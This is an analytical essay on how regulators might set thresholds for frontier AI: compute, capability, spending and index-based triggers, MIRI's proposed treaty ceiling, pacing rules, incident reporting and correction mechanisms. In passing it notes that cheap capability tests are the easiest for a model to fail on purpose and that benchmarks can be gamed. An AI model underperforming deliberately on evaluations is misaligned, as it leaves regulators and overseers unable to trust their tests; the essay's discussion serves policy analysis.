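*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey on these questions. It comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

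They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), but didn't want governments to do it alone either (−0.42).

Participants were most divided over whether some thresholds should use training compute, a statement that averaged 0.28. They mildly favoured using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (0.68), and agreed much more strongly that it shouldn't by itself determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Capability thresholds were more popular (1.13), but participants thought the limits of current evaluations make them hard to set and apply (1.21). They were also split on whether development should stop when a model crosses one.

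Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it (0.79). This may be because companies pay for most false alarms, but the private-sector group was small, with at most about 36 people.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked survey respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and may have implied that they were. The survey also took place just as the first reasoning models appeared, so the answers predate most of the evidence on how much developers can improve a model's abilities with little extra compute. The research literature was still divided a year later. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites some authors who support compute thresholds, some who reject them and some who would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to the risk.

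### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the few companies that build the most powerful systems, regardless of which models they train. The rules could apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research or compute passes a threshold. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their risky products change too quickly for a law to list. The companies' duties would also cover dangers that no model test reveals, such as an employee sabotaging the systems that keep models under control.

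Events since then have strengthened their case. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, and unreleased internal models were behind it. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered those models, and a compute threshold could easily have missed the acceleration. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, because a model can cause harm without being released.

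Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of company-level triggers. They cite DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, and warn that ordinary measures of size would also cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test based on AI spending would exclude those large firms but could still miss small companies like DeepSeek. The cheaper a frontier capability is to copy, the more often companies below the spending threshold will have it.

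The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from July, mixes the two approaches. It covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and adds two higher tiers. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, and must let a licensed outside body assess it continuously. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* welcomes the spending test because it catches laboratories that spend heavily but earn little. But the revenue floor still applies, so a laboratory that sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

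### A low ceiling

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from the same uncertainty but proposes much stricter rules. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. Its proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP when the run further trains an existing model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would otherwise need approval and monitoring. People could keep using older models, including those trained above the limit.

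A training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. Nobody knows how much compute a catastrophic model would need, so MIRI set the limit far below the frontier models of the time, even though it did not consider those models dangerous in that sense. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

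Under the error-cost rule, this argument depends on how much more harm a miss does than a ceiling. If a miss does 10,000 units of harm and a ban still does 50, the cut-off falls to 0.5%. In the example of 200 models, even those that the proxy cleared have a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should ban them all. But a worldwide ceiling does much more harm than a ban on one model, because it would stop most new general-purpose models, including those that would have helped medicine and science. If that harm is 5,000 units, the cut-off is back at 33%. MIRI accepts that too low a limit would forgo a huge amount of value, and proposes exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

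Other proposals for international agreements show how little anyone knows about where to set a ceiling on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Only four specify a ceiling, and those range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

A fixed ceiling would also become less effective as methods improve. MIRI's treaty would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, and that restriction would be far harder to enforce than a limit on large data centres. Monitoring would begin at clusters of 16 H100 chips. MIRI concedes that governments probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters that small, though a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the ceiling.

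### Capability thresholds, indices and research compute

MIRI says it would ideally limit capabilities directly, but fears that by the time anyone can measure a dangerous model's capabilities, it may be too late to contain the model. For less extreme dangers, testing before release may be early enough, and a capability threshold then has the great advantage of being based on something close to the harm.

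The first test of each model can be cheap, which weakens Transformer's objection that every model would need expensive tests. In the example of 200 models, also testing the 172 that the proxy cleared would find one more dangerous model. If missing a dangerous model counts as a loss of 100, the extra tests are worthwhile as long as each costs less than 0.58 in the same units. Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted each benchmark in their European proposal to cost at most $1,000, which is a thousandth of the price of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. A short automated test of hazardous knowledge for every model of that size would hardly put startups out of business. But the cheapest tests are also the easiest to fail on purpose, so regulators should respond to a low score with less scrutiny but never certify a model as safe because of it.

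Some proposals from 2026 use capability measurements to limit how fast companies progress. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offered some tentative designs. In one, companies would have to devote perhaps 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave about 5% for everything else, including secret work on stronger models. The government would adjust these shares according to a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private benchmarks to make it harder to game.

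Another of their designs would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some minimum time earlier, such as nine months. At the recent rate of progress, a nine-month-old model would be about ten index points behind the frontier. This rule would be simple to state and would require no dangerous-capability test, but auditors would have to know which model wrote which piece of code.

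Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly, with outside assessors judging how much risk each company poses. Their example limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which would still allow each company about an 11% chance per year. Current methods are nowhere near precise enough to measure whether a company meets such a limit.

An index is also an unreliable trigger for these limits. In August, Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* Whether a rule tightened would have depended on which measure it used. Fist and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefer conditional rules. The government would specify in advance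 which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what level. It would then encourage any company that crossed that level to move resources into safety or into applications of existing models. Fist and colleagues haven't proposed numbers for those levels.

Companies already collect some of the data that such rules would need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents could finish alone rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI thinks developers should have to publish indicators like this. OpenAI chose the tasks and estimated how long people would take to do them, so for now regulators could use the figure to require an explanation of a sudden rise, but not to limit research.

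### Preparing for the models that regulators miss

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means measures such as repairing software flaws faster, detecting outbreaks better and producing vaccines more quickly. These measures reduce harm whichever model causes it, so they work even if every proxy fails. They also lower the cost of a miss in the error-cost rule. If better defences cut that cost from 100 to 50, the cut-off for a ban that costs 50 rises from 33% to 50%, and the regulator can ban fewer models.

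Fist and colleagues recommend similar investments as part of a "low-regret" programme. They judge each measure by whether it would still have benefits if the feared risks never appeared, a test that vaccines and secure software easily pass.

But defence keeps up better in some fields than in others. Fist and colleagues observe that defenders can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get it, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, but that nobody can patch people against a new virus in the same way. Defences also take years to build, and decisions about how much to spend on each depend on the same uncertain forecasts of what models will be able to do. Regulators therefore still need to look for dangerous models, even though resilience makes errors less harmful.

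### Correcting a threshold that turns out to be wrong

Whatever measure regulators choose, they can write the rule so that mistakes are easier to fix. A rebuttable presumption, like the EU's, lets developers contest false positives. Suppose developers succeed in clearing 15 of the 19 harmless models that the proxy flagged, and none of the dangerous ones. Of the 13 models left, 9 (69%) would be dangerous, so a ban would now pass the test it narrowly failed before.

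The benefit depends on what counts as proof, and small developers may struggle to afford the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly. None of this helps with false negatives, because the developer of a model below the threshold has no reason to contest its classification.

A safety margin reduces false negatives by setting the threshold below the point where danger is likely to begin. Its size should depend on how often the regulator can change the threshold. If the next review is two years away, the margin should be about tenfold if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and a hundredfold if it falls tenfold a year. A hundredfold margin would cover many more harmless models, so it makes sense only if the threshold triggers light duties.

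Frequent reviews allow a smaller margin. The House bill requires one at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Over those two and a half years, compute requirements would fall about 16-fold at the slower rate and more than 300-fold at the faster one. The bill also lets the official in charge, a new under secretary of commerce, raise the thresholds but not lower them. Heim and Koessler give good reasons for raising a compute threshold, for example if the models above it prove harmless or if falling prices bring in many small developers. But algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, and the bill would leave that to Congress.

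Another congressional proposal, from 2025, would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the systems it covered, subject to approval by Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Bommasani and colleagues argue that officials should be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold. This seems right, given how quickly reasoning training changed how much capability a FLOP could produce.

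Thresholds could also move automatically. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows an idea from bank regulation, where lenders hold larger reserves during a boom. Requirements for AI developers would tighten when capabilities rise quickly and relax when progress slows. A moving threshold is harder to game because developers can't plan a release to fall just below it, but this unpredictability also keeps honest developers from planning how to comply.

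With a purpose clause, officials and courts know what a number is for. The House bill has a good one: the under secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. But the thresholds can only rise, so the under secretary couldn't lower them if dangerous models turned out to fall below them. A purpose clause should come with the power to change the number in whichever direction its purpose requires.

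### Powers over a single model

When a proxy misses a dangerous model, the most direct remedy is to let regulators designate that model individually, as the European Commission can. The House bill goes further and lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill describes the limits on this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the government must justify the order, and can then go to court.

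Time limits reduce the harm from a false alarm. If a mistaken permanent ban does 50 units of harm but a mistaken short suspension does 10, the cut-off for acting falls from 33% to 9%, so regulators can act on weaker evidence. However, the bill's power covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, so regulators couldn't use it to stop a dangerous model that the compute threshold had missed, which is where an exceptional power would be most useful.

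Such powers are also easy to abuse. De Mooy distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, fixed timelines and accountability, from discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. She puts the American government's actions in the summer of 2026 closer to discretion. They included suspending Anthropic's models and limiting the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks to organisations chosen by unpublished criteria. A regulator could keep its test questions secret and still publish the grounds for designation, the deadline for a decision and how to appeal.

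### Incident reports and the data to check proxies

Regulators can collect incident reports without anyone having to predict which models are dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of harms, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones, and combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. They warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines, and that an agency needs staff to investigate the reports it receives.

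Existing reporting deadlines vary. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and the House bill would do the same. A federal reporting requirement may be politically possible. After the November elections, 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* described signs of support in both parties for compulsory reports to Congress, perhaps enough to override a presidential veto.

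Incident reports are the closest thing that people validating a proxy have to the outcome data used in medical research. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they provide evidence before a catastrophe happens. But under the American laws, only developers above the compute threshold must report. If a smaller model causes an incident, the regulator may never hear of it, and the threshold will then look like a better proxy than it is. Voluntary reports from users would partly fill this gap.

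Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that developers who test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary could be exempt from compulsory incident reports. The exemption would encourage testing, but researchers need incident reports on those same models to compare their test results with what happened later.

Incident reports are useful for this purpose only if researchers can match them to the model's training compute, its benchmark and hazard scores, and the effort testers put into elicitation. Companies keep much of this information private. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for developers to share more about how AI progress works, but would make disclosure compulsory only for risk management. That requirement would not cover training compute and other inputs, which researchers need to check the proxies that are easiest to measure. Where publication would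 help attackers or competitors, a developer could give the figures to the regulator alone.

Even with full disclosure, validation would be slow, which is a reason to start collecting the data now. If a proxy caught 18 of the first 20 models that turned out to be dangerous, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Company proposals don't always help. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan for federal law gives much more detail on overriding state laws than on measuring models or defining thresholds.

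### One model under several rules

Suppose a company with $40 million in annual revenue spends $300 million a year on AI. It uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, partly on a stronger model's outputs. The new model's general benchmark scores are a year behind the frontier, but it matches the leading models on virology and hacking tests.

| Design | Does it cover the model? | What the answer depends on |
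|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not automatically | The Commission could designate it, but someone would first have to notice it |
| State laws and the House bill | No | It would need about 17 times as much compute |
| Executive Order 14409 | Only if the developer takes part | Its hacking skill might qualify; its virology would not |
| Anthropic's framework | No | It falls short on compute, revenue and spending |
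| Company rule with a $1 billion spending test | No | The same model from a large laboratory would be covered |
| Threshold on a general index, set near the frontier | No | Its strength is in two narrow fields |
| Threshold on the number of users | Not at release | It would need to become popular first |
| Compulsory hazard tests for all models of this size | Yes, before release | Testers would have to bring out its abilities |
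| MIRI's ceiling | Yes, the treaty would prohibit it | A developer might avoid the ban by cheaply retraining an older model |

Only the measures in the last two rows catch the model in time without relying on luck or goodwill, and the ceiling does so by banning almost every other model of that size. A high score on the compulsory tests would not justify an immediate ban. In the example of 200 models, one of the 172 below the threshold was dangerous. Suppose a hazard test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. One high score then raises the chance that a model below the threshold is dangerous from 0.6% to about 21%. Given the earlier costs, that justifies a short suspension while experts look more closely, but not a ban.

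If a second, equally good test with independent errors also gives a high score, the chance rises to about 92%, and a ban is easy to justify. To keep the errors as independent as possible, the regulator should use a realistic task for the second test if the first was written.
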